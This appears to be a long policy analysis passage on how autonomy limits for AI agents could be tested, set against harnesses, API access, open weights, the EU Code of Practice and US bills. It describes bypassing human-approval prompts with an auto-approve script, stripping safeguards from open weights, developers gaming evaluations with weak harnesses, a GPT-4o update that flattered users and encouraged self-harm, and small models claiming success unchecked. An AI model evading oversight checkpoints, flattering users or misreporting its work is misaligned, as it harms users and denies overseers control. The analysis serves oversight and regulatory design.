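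Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. Steinberger had joined OpenAI by then, so neither side was neutral.

Anthropic kept changing its terms for subscribers who used outside harnesses. In May, it promised them a separate monthly credit, worth $20 to $200 according to the code editor maker Zed, but it put the credit on hold in June. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* stated that outside apps still drew on subscribers' normal limits, although a July post by Invidious Musings, *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), quoted a notice of per-token charges in one such harness. Since October, some plans have included monthly API credits.

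#### What the restrictions did and didn't tie

Anthropic limited a discount to its own harness, but anyone could still use the model at API prices. A customer with enough money could build the same agent in February or May as in December, so the restrictions didn't change the harness gap, though they made large amounts of computing more expensive. Most hobbyists won't pay $1,000 a day, but a company might if it expects the agent to do the work of several employees.

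The episode suggests that a developer can detect many outside harnesses and will act against them when enough money is at stake. Besides leading to the mistaken bans, Anthropic's enforcement angered customers, and OpenAI tried to win them over. OpenCode's creator announced a plan with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their subscriptions in OpenCode. After the May changes, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

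Anthropic at least saved computing capacity in return. A developer that restricted its model to its own harness solely to respect an autonomy limit would lose customers in the same way, and would also give up its API revenue.

### Selling the model only inside the product

A regulator could require developers to sell a model only inside a product that has passed the test. This would close most of the harness gap, because customers could no longer write their own loop around the model.

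Customers could still put a second harness around the product. VentureBeat describes a popular plugin for Claude Code that feeds failures back to the agent until its code passes the tests. A program that clicked "approve" every 20 steps would let Docket run without a user. An evaluator would have to test Docket with additions like these, because otherwise customers could still run it with more autonomy than was tested, despite the rule.

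The main objection is that such a rule would harm competition and outside research. METR could compare Claude Code with a plain loop only because it could run the model outside Anthropic's product. Without API access, researchers could not measure the harness gap, and a developer could claim it was small with little risk of contradiction. Companies that build harnesses would depend entirely on their largest competitors, which is already a problem for them. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all of its direct access to Claude. A legal duty to restrict access would give developers a respectable excuse for doing the same to any rival. The rule would also harm many customers who use an API to translate or sort documents and have no interest in agents.

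Supporters of the rule could reply that it need only cover models that come near the threshold in a strong harness. It could also exempt approved researchers, and rival toolmakers whose own products pass the test. Exempting researchers would answer the research objection fairly well, if someone other than the developer approved them. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in August 2025, after OpenAI reportedly used it to benchmark its own models and test safety responses. Anthropic considered this a breach of its ban on competing uses, but an independent body might have wanted some of that testing to continue.

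The reply is weaker on competition. A small toolmaker would have to pass a test before it could sell anything, and might need special permission even to experiment, while the developer could try out harnesses freely. These restrictions seem too strict for most models. They could be justified for a model that would be dangerous in any competent harness, but then a regulator should also ask whether the shipped product is safe enough to sell.

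### Vetting API customers

A milder rule would leave the API open to customers who identify themselves, describe what they are building, and accept the stricter duties if their agent crosses the threshold. Hsu and colleagues' scheme for banks works somewhat like this, since each bank has to assess the agents it deploys.

Vetting can establish who a customer is more reliably than what they will build, but even identity can be hard to establish. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using Claude to build rival products, but staff at Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly used it through Cursor, a code editor. Cursor was Anthropic's customer, so checking its identity would have revealed nothing about xAI. Many API customers resell access this way.

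An honest description of an agent can also soon become outdated. Lin and colleagues' search rewrote a harness ten times in less than a day and a half. A customer whose agent had a 5-hour time horizon at sign-up might, without noticing, have one with a 9-hour horizon by the end of the week. So vetting would have to continue after sign-up, with some monitoring of customers' agents.

It is still useful for assigning responsibility. A customer that has agreed to test any agent that might cross the limit can't later claim that the rule applied only to the developer.

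### Testing the API as a product of its own

Evaluators could also treat API access as a separate product and give it its own score:

A_API(M) = the highest A(M, h, b) over all harnesses h in a set S

S would be a published list that includes the developer's own harness, several strong outside ones, and perhaps one found by automated search. The budget b should be what a serious customer would pay for. Suppose Docket's model has a time horizon of 3 hours in Docket, 6 in a plain loop and 9 in the best outside harness. Docket is under the 8-hour limit, but the API is over it with the best harness, so the developer needs a licence to sell API access but not Docket.

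Zhang and colleagues' paper on disclosing the harness recommends either running every model in one fixed harness or varying the harness systematically. A fixed harness makes it easier to rank models. For an autonomy limit, testers need to vary the harness and use the highest result rather than the average, because customers will presumably keep whichever harness works best.

Taking the highest score biases the result upward. If five harnesses were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. A tester can avoid this by choosing the best harness on one set of tasks and measuring it on another, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues did. But with only 89 tasks to divide, both the choice and the measurement would be imprecise.

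This option is probably the best default of the three, because it tests what the developer sells to API customers and leaves the API unrestricted if the model stays below the limit in every harness. It also gives developers much less reason to ship a weak product alongside an open API. If the API fails the test, the regulator can still require vetting or restrict access.

A test like this would miss many specialist harnesses. Evaluators who tried only general-purpose harnesses on Opus 4.5 would not have found whatever LatchBio added, and no regulator could build a specialist harness for every profession. The API score is therefore a minimum for what customers can achieve. The developer could reasonably be responsible for testing the API in general-purpose harnesses, and a company like LatchBio could be responsible for testing its own specialist product.

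## When the model's weights are public

An API customer can build a new harness around a model, but the developer still runs the model and can close the account. Once the weights (the trained parameters) are public, people can run their own copies, and the developer can't see what they do or cut off their access. A regulator who wants to test the product as shipped then has to decide what counts as the product.

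### Three kinds of release

The simplest release is a file of weights with some documentation and no harness. Weights alone take no actions, so a literal shipped-product test would give every such model a time horizon of zero. In the earlier notation, A(M, h₀, b₀) has no value for h₀. An evaluator could supply a harness, but the score would then depend on the evaluator's choice, and the test would no longer measure the shipped product. Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it can do many-step tasks alone or "can easily be made to" do them. Since a basic loop is easy to write, a bare file of weights could qualify under this definition.

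A developer might instead include a sample harness. The Chinese company Moonshot came close to this in 2026 when it published its Kimi K3 model with tools for running AI agents at scale (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). A sample gives the evaluator something to run, but it makes the incentive problem worse. Docket's developer had to give up 15 units of revenue to ship a weak product, whereas a developer whose sample harness stops after 20 steps loses almost no revenue, because serious users were going to write their own harnesses.

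In the third kind of release, the developer offers a full product alongside the weights. Moonshot put a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, into its apps and API on October 23, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. A test of the app would accurately describe what the app's users get. But the pause every 20 steps is part of Docket's code, so if Docket's developer released its model this way, people who downloaded the weights would have a pause only if they wrote one. Moonshot ran most of its own launch benchmarks inside Anthropic's Claude Code rather than its own harness, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

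A regulator cannot respond to a bad result in any of these cases by having the model withdrawn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the file, but existing copies would keep working.

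The test therefore has to come before the weights are published, and staging the release can make time for it. Moonshot's plan left at most 12 days between releasing the app and releasing the weights, less than half the month that METR's example protocol allows for testing. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, went further with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

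### What a download adds

API customers already choose the harness. People with the weights can also change several other things, starting with the computing budget. No developer sets their prices or rate limits, so only their hardware limits how many copies they can run and for how long. For a small model, that may cost little more than the electricity. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so running it takes specialised machines that a company can rent but most individuals won't.

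Users can also train the model further. Some developers sell limited training through their APIs, but they can inspect the training data and refuse a job. With the weights, a company could train the model on records of its own long projects without the developer's approval. Casper and colleagues note that a little further training and longer reasoning time can together raise a model's abilities well above the advertised level, and that researchers poorly understand this hidden capacity.

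Further training can also remove refusals, and thousands of modified text models without them are already in circulation. Refusals rarely limit autonomy, as the previous section explained. But a developer might also train a model to stop and consult its user, and users could train that habit away. A trained habit is a little harder to remove than an approval prompt, because retraining takes some skill. Still, Casper and colleagues estimate that undoing even relatively resistant safeguards might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

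Finally, users can fit the harness and the model to each other. An API customer can search automatically for a better harness, but the developer may update or retire the model it was built for. Users who download the weights can keep the same model for as long as they like, and can also train it inside the new harness. Some models do much worse outside the harness they were trained in, so this training could presumably help a good deal.

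Not everybody will do these things. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide users into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on existing software and don't modify the weights
- skilled developers with a single machine and public training tools
- professional teams that can retrain a model fully and engineer agents
- well-resourced actors with money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's

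Once a professional team publishes a stronger version of the model, an ordinary user can download it as easily as the original.

### A harness for small models

In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested how much a fitted harness can help models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Such models often stop with files missing, repeat one action until time runs out, or claim success without checking. Mingbird, which is free and open source, handles these failures outside the model. It disables a tool that the model keeps calling in the same way. When the model says it has finished, the harness checks whether it did any work, runs the task's own tests if there are any, compares the model's summary with the files that exist, and looks for unfinished steps in the plan. If a check fails, Mingbird refuses to end the task and tells the model what to do next, whereas Docket's harness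 halts a more capable model every 20 steps.

Wang and Huang ran four open models in each of four harnesses on 18 tasks, for a total of 288 runs. The tasks included cleaning a dataset, fixing a bug and auditing an organisation's privacy compliance. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes, or three hours for the longest tasks. A program then scored the files left at the end, giving partial credit. The table shows average scores out of 1, by the number of parameters in the model.

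| Parameters | Mingbird | Goose | OpenCode | agent-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.821 | 0.271 | 0.017 | 0.247 |
| 4 billion | 0.876 | 0.801 | 0.465 | 0.706 |
| 12 billion | 0.906 | 0.772 | 0.539 | 0.576 |
| 35 billion | 0.941 | 0.679 | 0.896 | 0.092 |
| All four models | 0.886 | 0.631 | 0.479 | 0.405 |

The smallest model, run in Mingbird, beat every model run in the other three harnesses except the largest model in OpenCode. In those three harnesses, the smallest model did little, stopping within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs.

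To measure how much the completion checks contributed, Wang and Huang ran the smallest model on 18 new tasks, three times each. It averaged 0.861 with all the checks and 0.710 when Mingbird only showed it the task text again before it finished. The difference of 0.152 has a 95% interval of 0.064 to 0.246. The gap between Mingbird and the other harnesses did not close when every harness's prompt included an instruction to verify the work.

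Some of Mingbird's lead reflects how poorly the rival harnesses fit the test. Wang and Huang wrote the tasks themselves, and on two of them Mingbird could run the test file used for scoring. They ran everything on Windows, while the rival harnesses were designed for large cloud models and Unix-style systems. They also treat agent-mini's score of 0.092 with the largest model as a technical failure. Still, a second model of about 2 billion parameters scored 0.779 in Mingbird and at most 0.239 in the rival harnesses, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual model.

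For an autonomy limit, it matters more whether strong open models have gaps like this. With the 35-billion-parameter model, Mingbird led OpenCode by only 0.045, which could easily be chance. The far larger Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, according to NVIDIA. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page says that Moonshot used its own harness, and gives 67.3 for the bare-bones mini-SWE-agent. Larger models may be able to do much of Mingbird's work themselves. That is only a guess, since Wang and Huang tested one model per size in the main comparison. Starace's 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 is also a reason not to rely on it.

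### Borrowing tests from closed models

Tse and colleagues think it reasonable to assess a closed model as its provider intends to run it, with the provider's instructions, refusals and monitoring in place. They warn against using evaluation practices designed for closed models on open weights. For these, they want developers to measure the greatest capability that a well-resourced user could reach through further training. Z.AI, a company that publishes model weights, developed the framework and its case for stricter testing of open weights jointly with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation.

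Their proposal changes what the evaluator has to maximise:

A_open(M) = the highest A(M′, h, b) over the versions M′ that users could make from M, and the harnesses h and budgets b they could use

The API score in the previous section came from varying the harness while keeping the model fixed. When the weights are public, the model can vary too, and nobody can try every version. Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what users could achieve than ordinary testing does. The result isn't strictly an upper bound, because an evaluator who tries ten modifications learns only what the best of the ten can do, and an eleventh might do better. But it is still much closer to what users could achieve than the result of a run in a sample harness.

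Casper and colleagues also consider tampering tests necessary, and find that developers rarely report them. Of the ten most-downloaded language-model families released in 2025 that they reviewed, only gpt-oss had a reported test. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. In a broader review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that one of 37 open-weight families met all four of their proposed criteria and that most met none. Casper and colleagues worry that the lack of common tampering tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A step limit in a sample harness would be one such safeguard.

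Evaluators sometimes test closed models without the safeguards in the shipped product. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, a government evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability included American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, though the public versions keep them on. The evaluation therefore compared the models themselves, which is the comparison someone worried about downloadable models would want.

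These publications are mostly about misuse, and Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Someone who wants to limit autonomy because of loss of control therefore can't cite their framework as evidence of that danger. The argument about measurement still applies, because a user can replace the harness whichever risk the regulator is worried about.

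### Limits built into training

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in a way that would still work after people downloaded the model. It had noticed that this ability rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

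Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test of how well a model exploits real software flaws. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

As a rough estimate from the earlier curve, the removal would have cut the model's time horizon on such work by a little more than half if all the tasks were equally long and β were 1. The released model's horizon would still be over eight times K3's, so general progress in the model outweighed the effect of the removal several times over.

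Removing training data lowers A(M, h, b) in every harness, including ones that Moonshot has never seen, while a cap in the app lowers it only for h₀. A test of the shipped product can't distinguish the two limits, because either could cause the same 9.5-point drop.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences, because users can't reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Users can still teach the model that ability, or supply the missing information while it runs. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had learned little about biological threats could answer questions about them when given a suitable text.

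Limiting autonomy by filtering training data would be harder than limiting hacking. A developer can look for documents and tasks about hacking, but persistence over many steps is part of all the programming and office work that makes an agent useful. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works better for whole technical fields than for simple tendencies, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones.

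Aguirre suggests training "myopic" systems that plan poorly, but admits that it may be hard to make a very capable, general model that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. A developer who left long tasks out of training would also have a worse product. Users could then train the model on long tasks themselves, and nobody seems to have measured how much work that would take.

### How much modification to assume

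Aguirre argues that open-weight models should get no exemption from safety rules, and that regulators should assume users will remove any guardrail that can be removed from a widely available model. Aguirre expects closed models to spread as well unless their developers can give very high assurance of keeping them secure. On this view, a limit in the shipped harness offers no protection, because users can avoid it by running the model in a different harness.

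Defenders of open release can reply that most people run ordinary configurations. Few users will retrain a model with trillions of parameters, and a sensible default in a popular app would restrain many of them. This matters if the aim is to reduce the total number of unsupervised agents, but it is a weaker argument against a limit meant to stop rare but very dangerous systems, because one modified copy might be enough to cause serious harm. People also often run open-weight models in software the developer didn't make. Someone who runs a small model at home may well use Goose, OpenCode or Mingbird, so even a test of typical use would have to include third-party harnesses.

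The objection about cost seems stronger. A few million dollars and a month of testing might be reasonable for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but would be far too much for a 2-billion-parameter model adapted to sort invoices. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators should look for less burdensome tests that work equally well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying the openness of a release to the model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting. A heavy rule could drive out small developers and lose some of the benefits of openness, such as research that needs direct access to the weights. Outsiders can also rerun a test on public weights without the developer's permission, which is useful to a regulator.

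Much of this is compatible with Aguirre's tiers, which place no duties on systems that are weak in all three properties. An evaluator who assumes that users will modify a model knows what to test for, but not how much testing each release needs. Tse and colleagues accept simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier and reserve the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models.

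A regulator could therefore start with an inexpensive run of the unmodified weights in a good public harness. If the time horizon was two minutes, a user would have to raise it 240-fold to reach an 8-hour limit, and the evaluator could reasonably stop there. If a model came closer to the limit, the evaluator would train it further and search more thoroughly for harnesses before publication. The first run still needs care. An evaluator who screened Wang and Huang's smallest model in OpenCode would have recorded a score of 0.017, although a free download would have raised it to 0.821.

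## How current rules and bills describe the system to be tested

Docket's licence is imaginary, and lawmakers writing real rules for advanced AI have mostly started from the model and the company that trained it. A developer therefore gains less from shipping a weak harness than it would if only the product were tested. But somebody still has to decide what software surrounds the model during a test. The European Union's code of practice leaves that mainly to the developer, while an American bill from July 2026 leaves it mainly to a licensed outside verifier.

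### The European code of practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Relying on the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Its safety chapter applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", not to AI systems, so it does not cover Docket itself. The chapter does apply to Docket's developer if the developer also provides the underlying model and that model carries systemic risk. A company that bought API access and merely built Docket around another company's model would have no duties under the chapter.

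Although the chapter is about models, developers who sign the Code accept that they should also consider the system architecture, other software that people may combine with the model, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. In the notation A(M, h, b), the first two belong to h and the third to b. Samwald and colleagues say the reason is that these things can change how well safeguards work, as a customer's harness would with Docket's pauses.

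Appendix 3.2 makes this principle a testing requirement. Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested. They must also match the model's expected context of use, taking account of the integrations the developer plans and those it knows people use with similar models. The Code's definition of "model" covers all relevant versions, which should stop a developer from testing a weak version and selling a stronger one.

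Suppose again that Docket's model has a time horizon of 3 hours in Docket, 6 in a plain loop and 9 in the best outside harness, and that the developer sells API access. The 3-hour result would not satisfy Appendix 3.2, because API customers can easily write a plain loop and the developer knows that customers of similar models use better harnesses. The relevant figure is at least 6 hours and probably 9. Moonshot would be in a similar position with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it ran most of its own benchmarks in Claude Code and could hardly argue that it didn't expect people to use the model there.

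The scenario determines how strong a harness the evaluators need. If they are worried about a criminal group with skilled engineers, they have to match what those engineers could build. If the worry is that the model might slip out of control during ordinary office work, there is no misuser to match, and the harness they need depends on the expected use. The test might then leave out a harness that nobody uses yet, such as one an automated search would find in a day and a half, even if the developer acts in good faith.

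### What a weak product would still gain in Europe

The Code removes most of the reward for selling a weak product alongside an open API. A developer who sells the model only inside Docket is in a better position, because Docket is then the expected use. Three hours might be a fair result if the evaluators also tried obvious additions, such as a program that clicks "approve". A regulator would probably want this trade, since the developer gives up its API revenue to get the lower score.

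A weak harness could also help between full assessments. The Code calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. The developer chooses these points and has to justify them. They can depend on, for example, training compute, who has access, computing budget or the model's affordances (roughly, what its tools and permissions let it do). The lighter tests don't have to follow Appendix 3, but their results help determine whether the developer investigates further.

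Suppose Docket's developer plans to run a full assessment whenever a light test shows a time horizon above 5 hours. If the model scores 3 hours in Docket but 6 in a plain loop, only the plain-loop test would trigger the full assessment. The developer must still do a full assessment before putting the model on the market, but testing in Docket, the weaker harness, could delay a later one. The developer might not notice, because it is natural to run a quick automated test in software one already has.

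A third possible gain comes after the assessment. When a developer finds a model's risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to add safeguards and assess the risk again. Docket's developer might offer the 20-step pause as such a safeguard. Because people rarely refuse dangerous commands, the pause deserves only a little credit if the model is available only in Docket, and almost none if the model is also available through an open API.

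Developers probably gain the most from setting their own thresholds, rather than from changing the harness. Under the Code, they write their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and must justify both. The Code doesn't set a figure like Docket's 8 hours. A developer whose model scores 9 hours in an excellent harness could therefore set the next tier at 12 hours without weakening its product. In the notation used here, it would raise T instead of lowering A.

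The developer can't do this in secret, because it has to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must explain the tiers, describe the safeguards each would require, and estimate when the developer's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. An official who read that a 9-hour model was comfortably below the next tier could ask why. But a dispute about where a tier belongs is harder to settle than one about which harness the evaluators used, because somebody can check which harness they used.

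Two general principles in the Code make these gains less secure. First, developers accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A score of two minutes in a good public harness might do that, but a score of three hours in a harness that halts every 20 steps does not. Second, everyone should read the Code's measures in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. It would therefore be hard for a developer to justify testing only a weak product by relying on a narrow reading of "expected use".

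### Three American bills

American state laws already cover some of the same companies. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the technology-policy nonprofit FPF, compares California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with a federal draft. It contrasts their definitions concerning the developer's revenue, the scale of the harm and what counts as a safety incident. Under these definitions, a developer gains nothing by adding pauses to its product, because pauses don't change its revenue.

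Federal legislators have since gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates the model | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
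| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

The executive branch is already acting ahead of Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. They report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired on a few weeks' notice will need a harness quickly, and the developer's own is the easiest to get.

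#### Who and what the FRONTIER Act covers

The first version of the FRONTIER Act dates from July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The bill's coverage depends on training compute. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a "frontier model" is a general, adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer.

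The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models based on their training compute. A harness can't change that figure, so a developer can't avoid the bill by shipping weak software. But compute is a poor guide to autonomy. If better training methods produced a 9-hour model with half the compute, the bill would not cover it. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold as technology changes, but not lower it.

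A company that only builds harnesses is not a frontier developer, because the definition requires having trained, or started to train, a frontier model. LatchBio, for example, would not become one by building its biology harness, however much the harness improved Claude's results. Claude's developer would have the duty to foresee such improvements.

The bill's definition of "deploy" fits that arrangement fairly well. It means making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes offering it through an API or as a download. Before deciding whether to deploy a model or use it internally, developers must also assess whether it "has a capability" that could pose a catastrophic risk. This wording refers to what the model can do rather than what one product lets it do. If Docket's developer reported only the 3-hour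 figure, it would describe one deployment and omit another.

#### Who chooses the harness under the FRONTIER Act

For the largest companies, the bill provides for assessments by an *independent verification organisation*, a private body with a government licence. These are companies that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. To get a licence, an organisation submits a plan describing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate, and also sets minimum requirements for assessments.

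The verifier would therefore normally propose the harness, subject to the government's approval. It would have good reason to propose a strong one. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the required level of safety, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Obsolete methods are another ground for revocation. Suppose a verifier tested Docket as sold, reported 3 hours and approved the developer's safeguards. If customers then built 9-hour agents and one caused a disaster, the verifier would have trouble defending its choice of harness.

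The threat of losing a licence works only after something has gone wrong, or after somebody has noticed that it could. It would be better to add a sentence to the minimum requirements that makes verifiers test each model in several strong harnesses. Every verifier would then have the same starting point, and none would lose business by being stricter than its rivals.

The bill defines a verifier's assessment as a review of the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and handling of the risks it detects. A verifier could run the model to check these things, and the licensing rules refer to models that a verifier has assessed. Still, the main result would be a judgement about whether Docket's developer manages risk adequately, rather than a time horizon to compare with a limit.

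A wider group of companies would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The group includes any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months. The developer would hire the auditor and could pay it, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. The audit would check compliance with the framework, not its quality, so if the framework provided for tests in the shipped harness, an honest auditor would confirm that the developer had run them there. The government would have to prevent this in advance, through the minimum requirements for frameworks that the bill directs it to write.

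#### Where autonomy appears in the bill

The July text refers to autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. A risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In one kind, the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it.

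Approval prompts might therefore help a developer. Docket's developer could argue that a person approves the work every 20 steps, so Docket never acts without oversight. The reply would be that this oversight isn't "meaningful", because Docket's user sees only one step in 20 and would probably approve most of the dangerous ones. The developer's argument fails for the API, where there may be no prompts. It is also irrelevant to the other kinds of incident the bill lists, helping to develop weapons and evading human control, because neither depends on a lack of oversight.

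Developers would probably pay more attention to an exception for harm that a model causes "in combination with other software", if the model did not materially contribute. Suppose a customer's 9-hour agent emptied thousands of bank accounts. Docket's developer might say that its model could manage only 3 hours until the customer added the harness, so the harness made the harm possible. That argument seems weak, because the harness would have done nothing without a model deciding each step. The exception fits better where the model played a minor part, such as formatting a list that an ordinary program then used. Courts could reasonably disagree about cases in between, such as how much a model contributed to the later actions of a program it had written.

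The bill also addresses products that change after an assessment. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, allowing customers to train the model and adding a new feature. If Docket's developer passed the assessment with pauses and removed them a month later, the change might well qualify, depending largely on criteria that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. If a customer built a harness without pauses, the agent would change in the same way, but the definition seems not to cover this because the developer would not have changed how it deployed the model.

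#### One approval or several

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, Targeted News Service reported. A licence to release a model is closer to Docket's imaginary licence than anything in the July version of FRONTIER. Such a licence raises the practical problem of what one approval should cover. If it covers the model in general, a developer might obtain approval based on a chat window and open an API later. But requiring a new approval for every change of harness would mean developers were constantly applying, since products like Claude Code change all the time. A sensible compromise would be to approve the model separately for each way of supplying it (inside a product, through an API or as weights), because those are the changes that give somebody else control of the harness.

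#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft text followed on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three. They add that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

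Government evaluators would test models before companies deploy them, including for internal use. There may be no product on sale at that stage, so evaluators often couldn't test a shipped product. They would have the harness the company's own staff use, which might be much stronger than anything the company sells. Evaluators working inside the company could also see several harnesses. If they were free to choose among them, they would have an advantage over an outside tester who receives a single finished product.

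The draft's liability rules would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that includes models running in customers' harnesses, developers would bear some of the cost of the harness gap. In the earlier example, an expected liability of *L* for customers' agents would reduce API revenue from *a* to *a* − *L*. This would give the developer a reason to vet its API customers, and to close the API if *L* exceeded *a*. It would not make the strong product more attractive than the weak one, because the developer would bear *L* with either.

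Another part of the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated bounds. Measuring growth brings the harness problem back in a new form. If autonomy is the capability in question, growth between two models is

A(M₂, h₂, b₂) / A(M₁, h₁, b₁)

Suppose the rule allows at most a doubling each year, and in the best harness this year's model reaches 9 hours and next year's reaches 27. The company has broken the rule, because growth is threefold. But if it tested the second model in a harness where it reached only 9 hours, there would appear to be no growth. Using one old harness for both models would prevent this, but could still understate growth if the harness suited the new model badly. CAISI could instead run both models in the same set of current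 harnesses, with the same budget, and compare each model's best result.

The draft would also let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. This is the closest known provision to an autonomy limit in any of the three bills. Unlike Docket's, it would apply to how a company runs its own research, where the company controls both the model and the harness. An inspector should examine the harness in use, because the rule concerns how much people actually supervise the work rather than how far the model could get without them. The inspector could use reviewers' logs as evidence, as Hsu and colleagues propose for banks.

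## Testing the product after modest modification

A regulator could also test Docket after giving an engineer limited time and money to change it. Aguirre proposes something close to this in an appendix on legal liability. Under the scheme, anyone who builds or runs a highly general, capable and autonomous AI system would be liable for any harm it causes, however careful they had been. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from the model's developer even if a customer's harness had contributed to the harm.

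Several safe harbours would return a developer to ordinary liability, which in the United States depends on fault. They cover systems that use relatively little computing power, are weak or narrow, or come with a guarantee of safety. Another covers "passive" AI, which Aguirre defines as "very limited in its ability even under modest modification" to take actions or do complex, multi-step tasks without a person's direct involvement and control. Today's leading models are neither weak nor narrow and take a great deal of computing power to train, so a developer who can't guarantee safety would have to rely on the safe harbour for passive AI.

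Docket shows why the mention of modification matters. As sold, it waits for approval every 20 steps, so its developer might argue that a person is directly involved throughout. But a customer could spend ten minutes writing a script that clicks "approve", and Docket would then work alone on tasks that take a skilled human 3 hours. That autonomy is hardly "very limited", so Docket would probably lose the safe harbour, even though it passes the imaginary licensing rule with its limit of 8 hours.

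Aguirre's safe harbour also puts the burden of proof on the developer. An evaluator can test the shipped product just by running it, but to claim the safe harbour, the developer has to write a safety case and have it approved by an agency or an auditor with the agency's credentials. The developer must argue that *no* modest change would make the system autonomous, which is much harder to establish than the result of one test. Aguirre doesn't define "modest", and proposes that groups of companies develop the standards with nonprofits and government agencies.

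### The modification budget

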